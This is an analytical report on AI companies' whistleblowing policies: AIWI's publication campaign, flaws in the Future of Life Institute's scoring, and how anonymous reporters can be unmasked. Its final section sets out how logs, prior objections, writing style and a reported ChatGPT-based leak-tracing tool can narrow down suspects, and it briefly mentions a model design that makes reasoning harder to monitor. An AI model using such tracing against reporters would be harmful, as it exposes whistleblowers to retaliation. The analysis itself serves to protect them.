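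AIWI was founded in 2024 as OAISIS. Its leaders, Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl, are former technology entrepreneurs with a background in AI safety and open-source software. More than 30 organisations and experts backed the campaign at its launch, and the number later passed 35. Whistleblowing International Network's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025) lists Stuart Russell, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, Transparency International and the American nonprofit National Whistleblower Center among the backers. Russell had also endorsed the Right to Warn letter. No AI developer is on the launch list.

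Several signatories also evaluate the companies. The Future of Life Institute grades them partly on whether their policies are public. AIWI uses Transparency International's principles to assess policies, and Wim Vandekerckhove, who signed as an individual, helped review OpenAI's. Experts in a small field often agree, so this overlap is not improper, but the same criticism from AIWI and the institute does not amount to two independent opinions.

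### What the three levels measure

AIWI's *AI Companies*, the campaign's main web page, sorts companies by how much they disclose.

| Level | What the company makes public | Companies AIWI credited in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A statement that a policy exists, a general promise not to retaliate, and a contact address or hotline | All six |
| 1 | The full policy, including who is protected, what they can report, how investigations work, deadlines, appeals and rights to report externally | OpenAI |
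| 2 | Results, such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, outcomes, retaliation complaints and reporters' satisfaction | None |

AIWI considers Level 0 inadequate because outsiders learn almost nothing from it. Anthropic's short public statement, for example, lists three channels for staff: an emergency alert system, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for breaches of the RSP. An employee who read only that statement would know where to send a report, but not who would read it or when to expect a reply.

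The levels measure openness, not quality. A company could reach Level 1 with a terrible policy, and could reach Level 2 by publishing figures that show widespread retaliation. AIWI says this plainly, but makes it less clear by including in its definition of Level 1 an appeal process and a clear statement that the policy gives individuals enforceable rights. By AIWI's own assessment, OpenAI's policy has no appeal process and does not establish that its promises are enforceable, yet OpenAI gets a "Yes". This isn't strictly a contradiction, because AIWI describes the items as examples, but in practice a "Yes" means little more than that the document is online. AIWI could fix this by asking companies to state whether they offer an appeal, even if the answer is no.

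Level 2 figures would be more informative but harder to interpret. Suppose a developer with 3,000 staff discloses that it received four safety reports in a year, three of them anonymous. There may have been little to report, or most people may have been too frightened to report it. AIWI warns that a low number is not necessarily good. If the anonymous share rose the next year, staff might trust the company less, or more of them might have heard about the hotline. Such figures become useful after several years and alongside a staff survey. With only four reports, publishing the outcome of each could also expose the people who made them, so a small company might need to combine several years of reports.

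### Testing the arguments for publication

AIWI's broadest argument is that public feedback improves policies and that better reporting systems benefit companies. It cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms. Firms with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. AIWI also cites a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, which sells whistleblowing software. A third of the surveyed companies that had lost money to misconduct uncovered over 80 per cent of the damage through their whistleblowing channels.

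Both findings concern the use of a reporting channel, not the publication of its rules. The university's result is also a correlation, and well-run firms may simply receive more reports and fewer fines. The evidence supports having a good channel, but AIWI still has to show that publishing policies leads to one.

Because OpenAI's 2024 policy was public, AIWI could send the company 13 recommendations, and the 2026 revision at least partly addressed most of them. Anyone can also compare the two versions and see that OpenAI dropped its ban on trying to identify anonymous reporters. By contrast, outsiders might never find out if Google removed the 90-day limit it described to the Future of Life Institute.

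AIWI also argues that staff can't trust protections they don't understand and can't compare. Current employees can presumably read their own company's policy, so comparison mainly helps people choosing between job offers. But AIWI found in its interviews that some insiders are uncomfortable even asking about the rules. They could read a public policy on their own phones without telling anyone at work. This seems a stronger reason to publish policies than making them easier to compare, and it applies to people who don't plan to change jobs.

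AIWI's claim that publishing a policy reveals no trade secrets is the easiest to accept, since OpenAI has published two versions of its policy without obvious harm to its competitive position. The real drawback for a company is that staff can hold it to its published promises.

Companies in other industries have long published their whistleblowing policies. AIWI lists examples from ASML, which makes the machines that print computer chips, the steelmaker Tata Steel, the brewer Heineken and the bank ABN Amro. It also cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, which found that 54 per cent published statistics on whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports. These precedents show that publication is practical, but most come from the Netherlands, where the EU's Whistleblowing Directive already requires many of the procedures a company would be publishing. An American employer with at-will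 staff would be making promises that the law doesn't require. Microsoft's published statistics, which the Future of Life Institute cites, are a better precedent for the American developers.

### What a published document leaves out

The main objection to the campaign is that a written policy reveals little about how a company behaves. AIWI largely agrees, and lists ways a good policy can fail: managers retaliate informally, investigators lack resources, staff don't know the channel exists, or executives ignore the procedure.

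OpenAI was the only company with a "Yes" at Level 1 when it fired the three safety researchers in autumn 2026. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three also feared the company might retreat from a recent safety commitment, which OpenAI denies abandoning. Because the policy was public, outsiders could argue about the actual rules, though the policy could not settle the dispute.

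A good-looking policy might also encourage someone to use an unsafe channel. The National Whistleblower Center signed the campaign, yet it advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers, who must act in the company's interest. These positions are compatible because publication helps people see who runs a channel before they decide whether to use it. Most people will probably use internal channels anyway. AIWI notes that about 75 per cent of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally. That figure excludes people who reported only to their employer, so the share of all whistleblowers who first report internally may be even higher.

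Publication could also make companies more cautious about what they promise. A legal team that expects journalists to read a policy has reason to replace "will" with "aims to". Nobody can measure this effect without seeing the private drafts. Staff would be worse off if a generous private policy became a vague public one, though a company that would make a promise only in private may not expect to keep it.

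SB 53 already requires large developers to tell covered employees about their rights, so a company might argue that it doesn't need to publish its policy. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) describes late amendments that weakened safeguards critics had sought. The law also leaves out contractors, who may find it harder than employees to get a copy of an unpublished policy.

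Koch's later writing raises a more awkward problem for the campaign, which depends on companies agreeing to publish. In late September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which companies promised, among other things, to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding". Two days later OpenAI fired the three researchers, one of whom had been a contact for an outside evaluator. Koch and his co-authors argued that under voluntary self-policing, a company shares what it wants and hides the rest. A company could likewise publish its whistleblowing figures in good years and stop after a bad one.

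Koch has also pressed Congress for stronger laws. Sayidali and colleagues, including Koch, describe an amendment to the annual defence bill, introduced by Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons in June 2026, that would add protections nearly identical to those in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. That act does not require companies to have an internal reporting channel, so publishing policies would presumably remain voluntary under the amendment too.

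### What the campaign changed

Two companies published new policies within six months of the launch, but the campaign was only one of several pressures on them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI publishes its first policy |
| 30 July 2025 | AIWI launches Publish Your Policies |
| Late September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| By November 2025 | Anthropic tells the Future of Life Institute that it expects to publish more soon |
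| December 2025 | Anthropic publishes its policy on RSP noncompliance reports |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 12 January 2026 | OpenAI publishes its revised policy |

Anthropic is AIWI's most likely success. In its response to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), the company promised to share more. It did so after the campaign began, so the promise doesn't prove that Anthropic would have published anyway. But the institute was also applying pressure. Its survey asked whether each policy was public and told companies with private policies to explain why, and Anthropic wrote its promise in the space for that explanation.

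SB 53 is a weaker explanation for companies publishing their policies than the dates suggest, because it requires them to run a reporting channel and inform staff, not to publish the policy. It may still have made publication easier, because a company that has to check its rules against a new law has already done much of the work of preparing them for outside readers. Lawyers were encouraging these checks. *Whistleblowing in Focus*, a guide from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, tells companies that develop or use AI that new legislation makes robust reporting channels important.

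OpenAI published its first policy nine months before the campaign launched, so the campaign did not prompt it. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun revising the policy before the group's findings arrived, but the findings could still have influenced the final wording. SB 53 probably affected the timing of the revision more than the campaign did.

In January 2026, The Information suggested that OpenAI's update could pressure competitors to follow. By June, the other four companies, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral, still had no full public policy. Meta is planning an AI protocol, though probably more because of SB 53 than because of the campaign. Neither Meta nor Alphabet replied when Transformer asked in December whether they would publish their policies.

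One company, which Koch declined to name because he was still trying to work with it, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter about the campaign. Koch told Transformer that AIWI had offered the company help before and after the launch.

On this evidence, the campaign may have led Anthropic to publish its policy sooner, but it probably did little to persuade companies that didn't already want to publish. It has not brought any company to Level 2. Anthropic looked closest in December 2025, when it committed to monitoring and reviewing its system, but its current RSP omits an earlier promise to release periodic information on internal reports.

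### An out-of-date ratings table

In June 2026, AIWI's ratings table still had a "No" for Anthropic at Level 1, as it had in August 2025. This was wrong by AIWI's own account. Its December article announced a change in Anthropic's transparency level and counted only four of the six companies as not publishing their policies. The article called Anthropic's policy partial but treated the company as having published one.

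An accurate table would credit OpenAI with publishing a full policy and Anthropic with publishing a partial one. A plain "Yes" for Anthropic would be misleading because it still keeps some policies private. The error matters because public credit is most of what AIWI can offer companies for publishing. An executive at Meta who checked the table in June would have seen that Anthropic had apparently gained nothing by publishing its policy.

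### Pressure from shareholders

In 2021, four years before AIWI's campaign pressed Alphabet and other companies, the investment firm Trillium Asset Management asked Alphabet's shareholders to support an independent review of how well the company's whistleblower policies protected human rights. The proposal, quoted in Whistleblower Network News' *Alphabet Shareholder Requests Stronger Whistleblower Protections for Google Employees*, also called for a public report on Alphabet's website. Trillium's request was close to AIWI's Level 2, since the review would have examined whether the policies worked.

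The proposal followed Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who was working on a paper about the dangers of large language models. She accused the company of retaliating when she raised problems with its culture. ITPro's *Google investor calls for policy review following firing of AI researcher* reports that Trillium called the treatment of Gebru and other critics "red flags". Trillium owned 63,078 Alphabet shares, worth about $140 million. This was a tiny part of Alphabet, whose founders control most of the votes through a special class of shares.

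Open MIC, a nonprofit that helped organise the proposal, thought Google's firing of another researcher, Margaret Mitchell, might have been retaliatory. In the group's *Alphabet shareholder pushes Google for better whistleblower protections*, its associate director, Hannah Lucal, responds to the firing by saying that Google used trade secrets and data policy as an excuse to retaliate against workers who organised. The later dispute at OpenAI raised a similar concern. A reporting policy offers little protection if the company can use its confidentiality rules to punish the person who reports, so a useful review would have to examine both.

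AIWI cites Trillium's proposal as evidence that better whistleblowing systems benefit companies. The proposal is weak evidence because it shows only that one investor thought so. It also adds little independent support, since Trillium and AIWI both use the George Washington University finding that more internal reports are associated with fewer fines and lawsuits.

Google still had no dedicated public policy five years later, and Trillium had turned to climate goals for data centres, the subject of its proposal for Alphabet's 2026 meeting (As You Sow, *Alphabet Inc*, 2025). The Canadian investor group SHARE (2026) says it joined Parnassus Investments and the Danish pension company PFA that year in asking Alphabet to make its Audit Committee formally responsible for overseeing AI development and its risks. The proposal was not about whistleblowing, but the committee already accepts complaints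 about Alphabet's most senior executives. A formal duty to oversee AI risk would give an engineer at Google DeepMind a stronger reason to send it a safety concern.

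## How the AI Safety Index scores the policies

AIWI bases its campaign on the assumption that outsiders can judge a policy once they can read it. The Future of Life Institute, which backs the campaign, gives the policies numerical scores in its AI Safety Index. It released the first edition in November 2024 and the fourth in July 2026. The July edition appears to be the latest, and the institute's home page still featured it in early December. That edition's evidence stops at 3 June 2026, so it doesn't cover OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers or Anthropic's July changes to its RSP.

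### Three indicators and a panel's grade

The Index grades companies in six domains, including governance and accountability. That domain has four indicators, one on the company's legal structure and three on whistleblowing.

The openness indicator measures how much of the policy an outsider can read without a login. The Future of Life Institute sorts companies by whether they publish nothing, fragments or the full policy. Within the top tier, it also looks for a policy that does not rely on unpublished documents, and for figures on reports and their outcomes. These tiers resemble AIWI's levels.

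The quality indicator is a score from 0 to 10, which the institute's own staff work out with support from AIWI.

The track-record indicator has no numerical score. The institute's staff compile past whistleblowing cases, disputed dismissals, non-disparagement agreements, leaders' statements about dissent, leaks and safety-related resignations. The institute's ideal company would have few leaks, no credible retaliation case in two years, and an anonymous survey in which at least 70 per cent of employees agreed that they could raise safety concerns without fear. Leaks are an imperfect measure, because a company that frightens its employees may also have few.

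The evidence comes from public documents and a survey with 16 questions on whistleblowing. In 2026 only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta answered those questions. Google DeepMind and Z.ai returned the survey but skipped them, and the other four companies did not take part.

Staff put all this into a grading sheet for a panel of seven outside experts. One of them is Stuart Russell, who also backs AIWI's campaign. Each reviewer gives every company a letter grade for the domain and decides how much each indicator should count. The Future of Life Institute converts the letters to numbers, averages them, and then averages the six domain scores into an overall grade. It keeps individual grades secret. Not every reviewer grades every domain, and outsiders can't tell how many graded this one. In late 2025 the institute required at least three assessments per domain, but that condition does not appear in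 its 2026 method.

The quality score is therefore only loosely connected to the final grade. If a reviewer gave all four indicators equal weight, this score would determine a quarter of the governance grade and about 4 per cent of the overall one. OpenAI's quality score rose between the last two editions, but its governance grade fell to C from C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Reviewers wrote that the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. DeepSeek and Z.ai fell from D to F even though their quality scores were zero both times. Some reviewers found nothing to evaluate at such companies, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation there.

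### How the quality score works

The institute's staff rate each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, and give 0 where they find no information. The items fall into five groups of different sizes. The institute does not publish its formula, but most of its averages match the mean of the five group means. Under that formula, an item in a smaller group counts for more.

| Group | Items | What full marks on one item add to the average |
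|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels, access and coverage | 8 | 0.25 |
| Protection of reporters | 7 | 0.29 |
| Investigation | 5 | 0.40 |
| Governance and quality checks | 5 | 0.40 |
| AI safety | 4 | 0.50 |

A rule on reporting to AI safety bodies thus counts twice as much as an anonymous hotline. The institute doesn't explain why, and the difference may just result from how staff grouped the items.

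Most averages rose between late 2025 and July 2026. The last column below shows the 2026 average recalculated from the table's item scores.

| | Late 2025 | July 2026, as printed | July 2026, from the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | 5.65 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | 5.38 |
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.85 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | 4.74 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.17 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
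| Mistral | Not assessed | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek and Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Three of the printed averages don't match the institute's own item scores. Google has 10 on all four AI safety items, but the table gives their mean as 9, which was correct in the late-2025 edition. xAI's five group means are also unchanged from that edition, although staff changed six of its item scores. Staff probably forgot to update the means in both companies' columns. Mistral's printed average is the same as Alibaba's, in the next column.

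Only the Google error affects the ranking. With the correct mean, Google ranks first in the Index for whistleblowing policy, ahead of Anthropic, although it has never published a dedicated whistleblowing policy.

### Where companies lose points

All nine companies score 0 on five items: monitoring for retaliation for at least a year after an investigation, measuring how well the system works, rules on keeping and deleting data, a secure record of each case, and regular certification by an outside body. Together these are worth almost 1.9 of the 10 available points.

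These zeros show that companies have made no public commitment on these matters, which is a fair criticism, but not that they do nothing. The Future of Life Institute did not ask about any of the five in its survey, so a company could earn the points only by publishing the information or volunteering it in a comment. SB 53 requires large developers to send anonymous reporters monthly updates, which they can hardly do without keeping case records.

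A company can also get a 0 despite having a weak form of the measure being scored. OpenAI and DeepSeek both get 0 for monitoring retaliation, although OpenAI briefly checks for it after some cases. This falls far short of a year of monitoring, but it is more than DeepSeek has promised.

Meta was the only company to earn points for governance, receiving 10 for training. The survey did not ask about training either, so the points probably come from Meta's harassment policy, which the table names as a source. Teaching managers to handle harassment complaints does not prepare them to recognise a report about a faulty biological-weapons test.

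Investigations are the other weak area. Only OpenAI scores for acknowledging reports within seven days, and only Google scores anything for appeals, with 5 out of 10. On the investigation criteria, Anthropic averages 3 and Meta 1.6.

### One disputed zero

The Future of Life Institute gives companies points for anonymous two-way reporting if they have a system that lets investigators and an anonymous reporter exchange messages. In late 2025, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each got 10 points. In 2026, Anthropic kept its 10, the other three got 0, and Mistral got 2, apparently for an anonymous channel it offers to users.

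Nothing OpenAI has published explains the drop. OpenAI still invites anonymous concerns through its Integrity Line, as it did under the 2024 policy. It also told the institute in its survey for both editions that technical protections back up its anonymous reporting. The 10 in 2025 was wrong if investigators cannot write back through the line, and the current 0 is wrong if they can.

The effect on the average is easy to work out. OpenAI's eight items on reporting channels add up to 67 points, a mean of 8.375. Its means for the other groups are 7.429 for protection, 5.6 for investigation, 0 for governance and 5.5 for AI safety:

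(8.375 + 7.429 + 5.6 + 0 + 5.5) ÷ 5 = 5.38

With the 10 restored, the channels add up to 77 points and their mean rises to 9.625:

(9.625 + 7.429 + 5.6 + 0 + 5.5) ÷ 5 = 5.63

Anthropic's average, by the same method, is:

(8.25 + 7 + 3 + 0 + 10) ÷ 5 = 5.65

Correcting the score on one of the 29 items would almost close the gap between the two companies. Google has a similar case for regaining points, because anonymous users of its helpline can check whether investigators have left them questions. The table below shows the top three companies' scores under different corrections and under a plain average of all 29 items.

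| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Recalculated from the items | 5.65 | 5.38 | 5.85 |
| With OpenAI's 10 restored | 5.65 | 5.63 | 5.85 |
| With Google's 10 restored too | 5.65 | 5.63 | 6.10 |
| Plain average of the items, nothing restored | 5.86 | 5.83 | 5.90 |

The plain average makes the point best. Out of 290 possible points, Google has 171, Anthropic 170 and OpenAI 169.

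Other scores are also debatable. OpenAI's score for protecting reports to AI safety bodies and regulators fell from 10 to 0, although its policy protects reports to outside authorities, including California's hotline for potentially catastrophic safety issues. Half marks on this item, together with the restored 10, would raise OpenAI to 5.88, above Anthropic. But OpenAI received full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, which its policy does not clearly provide. Anthropic's score on that item fell from 7 to 0, although under the RSP, reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct go to at least one board member.

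Some of these errors cancel out. A reader still can't learn from the score which of the three companies has the best policy.

### What the scoring rewards

The Future of Life Institute cannot verify companies' answers, and its inconsistent treatment of them makes this a bigger problem. In late 2025 it gave Google 0 for its claim to acknowledge reports within seven days and 2 for its 90-day limit on outcomes, and it repeated both scores in 2026. Full credit for both would add 0.72 to Google's current average.

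Yet Google scores 10 in both editions for protecting staff who go to the media as a last resort. This score also rests on a survey answer, which is hard to reconcile with Google's public code. The institute in effect accepted that answer while doubting what Google said about deadlines.

Anthropic and OpenAI had given the same answer about outside disclosure in late 2025, and each got 10 for it. In 2026 Anthropic got 0 and OpenAI 5. The institute does not explain the change. Its staff may have looked harder at what the two companies had published, whereas Google had no policy text for them to check. If so, not publishing its policy kept Google's score from falling. Publishing did raise Anthropic's scores on two other items. It got 10 points for making its policy accessible and 10 for using an outside hotline provider, up from 0 on both.

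Meta's score rose by about 2.6 points, more than any other company's, and much of that gain came from answering the survey. Meta did not answer it in late 2025 but did in 2026, and its mean on the AI safety items rose from 0 to 7.5, which accounts for 1.5 points of the gain. One of those items covers reports that a company has broken its own safety framework. Meta scored 10 on it after ticking the relevant box, though its protocol for such reports was still in development.

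The index gives little weight to a policy's breadth. Anthropic's published policy is much narrower than OpenAI's, but Anthropic scores 7 on the scope item and OpenAI scores 10, which changes the average by only 0.075. Anthropic more than makes up the difference by scoring 10 on all four AI safety items, partly because the institute also counts what the company said about its unpublished rules. An employee choosing between the two published policies would probably prefer OpenAI's, particularly for a concern like the evaluator's disputed test.

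AIWI also preferred OpenAI's policy in January 2026, but six months later the Index it had supported ranked the company third. The two judgments are compatible because AIWI compared only published texts, while the institute also credited private rules that Google and Anthropic had described to it. AIWI's approach is more useful to someone who wants to rely on a policy, because nobody can hold a company to private rules it reported by ticking a box.

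The score also cannot show which reports a rule covers. OpenAI gets full marks for prompt acknowledgement and for feedback within three months, although neither deadline applies to an AI Safety Concern.

### What the Index can still show

The Index's 29 items have barely changed between editions, but the scoring has, which makes editions harder to compare. Google reported no changes in 2026, but the institute's staff raised ten of its item scores and lowered one. Its average, calculated from the items, rose from 4.91 to 5.85. For xAI, staff reused the late-2025 survey answers but scored six items differently. A rise of less than one point could therefore come entirely from staff scoring the same policies differently.

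A change in score is more convincing if a reader can trace it to a document. OpenAI's scores on the two deadline items each rose from 0 to 10, and its January 2026 policy contains deadlines that the 2024 policy lacked. These increases added 0.8 to OpenAI's average, but the average rose by only 0.57, so its other scores fell slightly overall. Anthropic's 10 for accessibility likewise follows from the policy it published in December 2025.

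The large differences between companies are also meaningful. The top four score at least 4.7 and no other company reaches 1.2, a gap that no plausible correction would close. The lowest scores, though, mostly reflect a lack of public information. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute warned that its method was rather Western-centric and favored self-governance and information sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. DeepSeek's 0 means that the institute found no policy, but the company may still have one.

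The gaps that all the companies share are probably the most useful finding, because they do not depend on which company ranks first. Every company assessed scored 0 on eight items in late 2025 and on five by July 2026. Prompt acknowledgement is no longer a shared gap because OpenAI changed its policy. Appeals is no longer one because Index staff gave Google 5 points for rules that Google said had not changed.

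The institute could fix much of this without redesigning the Index. It could score published text and survey answers in separate columns, so readers could see how much of Google's lead comes from rules they cannot read. It could quote the passage behind each item score, which would have made the disputed zero easy to check. It could ask companies about record-keeping, training and outside certification before giving them zero on all three.

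## Whether anonymous reports stay anonymous under workplace monitoring

The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a zero for two-way anonymous reporting, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its Integrity Line "allows us to communicate with you while maintaining your anonymity". Even if that statement is accurate, the hotline can only hide information that passes through it. An AI developer has many other records that could identify a reporter, such as who opened a file, who attended a meeting and who recently complained about the same problem.

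### How an outside hotline hides a reporter

Suppose the engineer with the outdated biological-weapons tests decides to report anonymously. They open an outside firm's web form, describe the problem and perhaps upload a document. The form requires no login, name or email address. After they submit it, the system displays a random key that works as a password. The engineer has to save this key because the provider has no address to send a new one to.

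A case handler at the company then logs in to the provider's system, reads the report and types a question, which goes to a mailbox that the engineer can open with the key. The handler can tell that a reply comes from the person who wrote the report without learning who that person is. A company can use the same mailbox to send the monthly updates that California's SB 53 requires. However, the system cannot alert someone who left no contact details, so an engineer who checks the mailbox every two weeks could miss a question about a launch a week away.

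A web browser also sends the provider information that the engineer never typed, including the connection's IP address and the browser type. This metadata could point to a particular office or home, but the provider withholds it from the employer. OpenAI tells staff who use the Integrity Line anonymously that it has "no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". Anthropic has made a similar promise about the hotline that Navex runs for it.

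Both promises are about what the employer can see, but the provider may still hold the metadata for a time, and a court order or a break-in could expose it. An engineer who doesn't want to rely on the provider can connect through an anonymising network such as Tor, which hides their internet address from the website.

The promises also don't protect the report's contents. An uploaded file may contain its author's name or editing history, and a company can give each reader a slightly different copy of a sensitive document to trace leaks. OpenAI's line also accepts spoken reports, and the policy does not specify whether the company receives the recording or only a transcript. A colleague could recognise the voice in a recording.

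Outsiders can partly check whether a reporting form protects anonymity. They can see whether it opens without a login and whether it is on the provider's website or the employer's. With a browser's built-in tools, they can also check whether the page loads anything from the employer's servers, which could reveal the visit. They cannot see the provider's logs, its contract with the company or the case handler's screen. OpenAI and Anthropic could let an independent auditor examine all three and publish the result, but neither appears to have done so. The technology therefore falls short of the "verifiably anonymous" process that the Right to Warn letter requested.

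The most detailed public account of using an anonymous reporting channel comes from an Anthropic employee, who described it on a forum in 2024. The employee forgot the name of the internal shortcut, searched a list of shortcuts and found a two-page policy with a link to an outside reporting platform. The link worked from anywhere, so someone could report from a personal device or after leaving the company. The platform would issue a random password for later updates and messages. The employee reached the text box but did not submit a test report, so the account shows that the form opened but not how Anthropic handled reports.

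Another forum user asked what would happen if only one person could have written a report. The employee acknowledged that Anthropic could do little about that beyond its strong commitments against retaliation, and asked for suggestions.

### How identity leaks outside the hotline

A work laptop is the most obvious risk, because an employer can record which websites people visit on devices it manages. On an office network, encryption hides what someone types into a form, but usually not the name of the site. If only two people visited the hotline's site from the office on the day a report arrived, the company can narrow the likely reporters to those two without the hotline provider's metadata.

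OpenAI's policy links to the Integrity Line at a public web address and, in one place, through what appears to be an internal shortcut. An employee who clicks the shortcut passes through a company system first, which they can avoid by typing the public address into a personal phone on mobile data.

Opening the policy at work can also help identify who filed a report. Few people read a concern-raising policy in an ordinary week, so a list of its recent readers could be shorter than a list of people who opened the disputed test results. The Anthropic employee who searched for the shortcut would have left a record if the company kept such logs. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic can now avoid this risk by reading the published policies at home.

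Many shared-document systems record who opened a file and when. These records are most dangerous to people who opened files outside their normal work. An engineer who opened old results three times the night before a report arrived will stand out, but a safety researcher who opens such files every day will not.

The facts in a report can identify its author even without a log, if only a few people knew them.

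Earlier objections can also reveal who wrote an anonymous report. OpenAI prefers staff to raise AI Safety Concerns in ordinary discussion first and to use the hotline if that fails. This is usually sensible, but an employee who follows the advice has already told colleagues what the anonymous report will later contain. Anthropic's habit of raising problems in Slack has the same drawback, because Slack messages are easy to search and show who sent them and when. Anyone who might want anonymity later has to think about it before first speaking up.

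Writing style is the least certain of these clues. People have favourite phrases, punctuation habits and ways of building an argument. An employer may have years of each suspect's messages, and language models make it easy to compare those messages with a report. No public test appears to have measured how well a model can identify the author of an internal safety report from among a dozen colleagues. A short technical report offers few stylistic clues, but picking its author from a dozen candidates is much easier than searching the whole internet.

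The engineer could ask a language model to rewrite the report in a neutral style, but using a work account could add the draft to the company's records. Pasting confidential test results into a personal account could break the company's rules on sensitive information.

### From forty people to one

An anonymity set is the group of people who could have written a given report, as far as an investigator can tell. Suppose 40 people know that the biological-weapons results came from an early version of the model. An investigator can see from logs that 12 of them opened the results file in the week before the report, and three of those 12 had already voiced objections. Treating each clue as decisive would narrow the set from 40 people to three.

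The conclusion of the last step is too strong, because someone who objects openly may feel no need for an anonymous hotline. A more careful investigator might treat each of the three objectors as six times as likely to be the author as each of the nine quiet colleagues. The weights then add up to 27 (three sixes plus nine), so each objector has a 6 in 27, or 22 per cent, chance of being the author.

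Adding detail to the report can make the engineer easier to identify. OpenAI warns that it might be unable to investigate a misconduct report that is "too vague", so anyone who wants action has a reason to supply names, dates and places. Suppose the engineer adds that the head of testing dismissed the problem at Tuesday's launch meeting. Only four of the 12 people who had opened the file were at that meeting, and one of them had objected earlier. If the investigator considers that person six times as likely as each of the other three to have written the report, the probability that they wrote it is about 67%. If the investigator also thinks the writing style alone makes them three times as likely as each of the others, the probability rises to about 86%.

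| What the investigator learns | People left | Chance that the leading suspect wrote the report |
|---|---|---|
| Who knew the result | 40 | 2.5% |
| Who opened the file that week | 12 | 8% |
| Who had objected aloud | 12 | 22% |
| Who attended the meeting in the report | 4 | 67% |
| Whose writing it resembles | 4 | 86% |

The percentages depend on invented weights, but the method needs no metadata from the hotline. It can also lead the investigator to the wrong person. If the real author saw the results on a colleague's screen and never opened the file, the investigator ruled them out at the second step and is now 86 per cent sure that someone else wrote the report.

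An employee who has objected in public is the most likely to suffer if a manager misidentifies who filed an anonymous report. OpenAI's definition of retaliation covers harm done to people because they used their rights under the policy, or harm intended to discourage them or others from raising concerns. A wrongly suspected employee never filed the report, so they might have to rely on the second part of that definition or on their earlier objection. OpenAI could remove this doubt by protecting anyone a manager believes filed a report.

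If the engineer had left out the meeting, 12 people would have remained in the set. The engineer could have written only that the company should check which version of the model the testers used, then answered further questions through the hotline's mailbox. Answering is optional under OpenAI's policy. The first message might have been enough, because a handler with access to the testing logs could check the claim without knowing who attended the meeting.

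An evaluator who gave a model ten attempts at each of 20 questions cannot report the results anonymously if nobody else ran that experiment, because anyone who reads them will know who wrote the report.

### Evidence of monitoring at AI developers

There is little public evidence on how AI developers monitor staff, and most of it concerns OpenAI. This may be because journalists have looked more closely at OpenAI, and other companies could have similar systems that nobody has publicly described.

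The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a report by The Information about a tool for tracing leaks. When a news article about internal matters appears, OpenAI's security team reportedly gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can read company documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The tool looks for files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. The account comes from one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

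The reported method would also work on an anonymous safety report. If a security team replaced the news article with the engineer's report, the tool could narrow the list from 40 people to 12 almost at once. There is no public evidence that OpenAI or any other AI developer has done this. OpenAI's ban on identifying hotline users, which it dropped from its policy in January 2026, would have applied to such a search.

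Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal, gives more detail on how a leak investigation can reach private devices. According to the article, OpenAI's security team called Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the three researchers who were fired, into meetings in September. The team asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The inquiry reportedly began after an article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, which the company treated as a possible leak. This second-hand account gets the date of a related arrest wrong.

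In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they were the source of a leak to The Information. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes the company's statement that its investigation confirmed they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". That accusation is broader than leaking to a journalist. If both sides are telling the truth, OpenAI's search for the source of one leak led it to dismiss people who were not the source.

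The search may also have started with a fairly predictable list of people who knew the article's subject. The article that prompted the inquiry reportedly covered a design that makes the model's reasoning less visible. According to the letter, Korbak had studied why the reasoning of Astra-class models was harder to monitor. Any such list would probably have included Korbak, guilty or not.

A security investigation into something else could accidentally expose an anonymous reporter. Before filing a report, an employee may have asked a friend about it on Signal. If the security team reads that chat, it learns who wrote the report. Employees can refuse to unlock a personal phone, but at-will staff may reasonably fear losing their jobs if they do.

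### Security staff as both recipients and investigators

OpenAI's policy lists Global Security Investigations among the teams that can receive misconduct reports, and Security among those that typically lead investigations. The same policy counts leaks, the use of unapproved communication channels and the unauthorised removal of documents as misconduct. The people who receive a complaint may therefore also be responsible for punishing the reporter for how they gathered the evidence.

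Suppose an employee tells a security investigator that a manager falsified test records, and shows a photograph of the records on a personal phone. The investigator now has two cases, the alleged falsification and the employee's photograph. OpenAI's policy bans retaliation for the report but has no rule on whether the company can discipline the employee over the photograph. The policy exempts the removal of documents only where the law protects it, and the employee may not know whether the law applies here.

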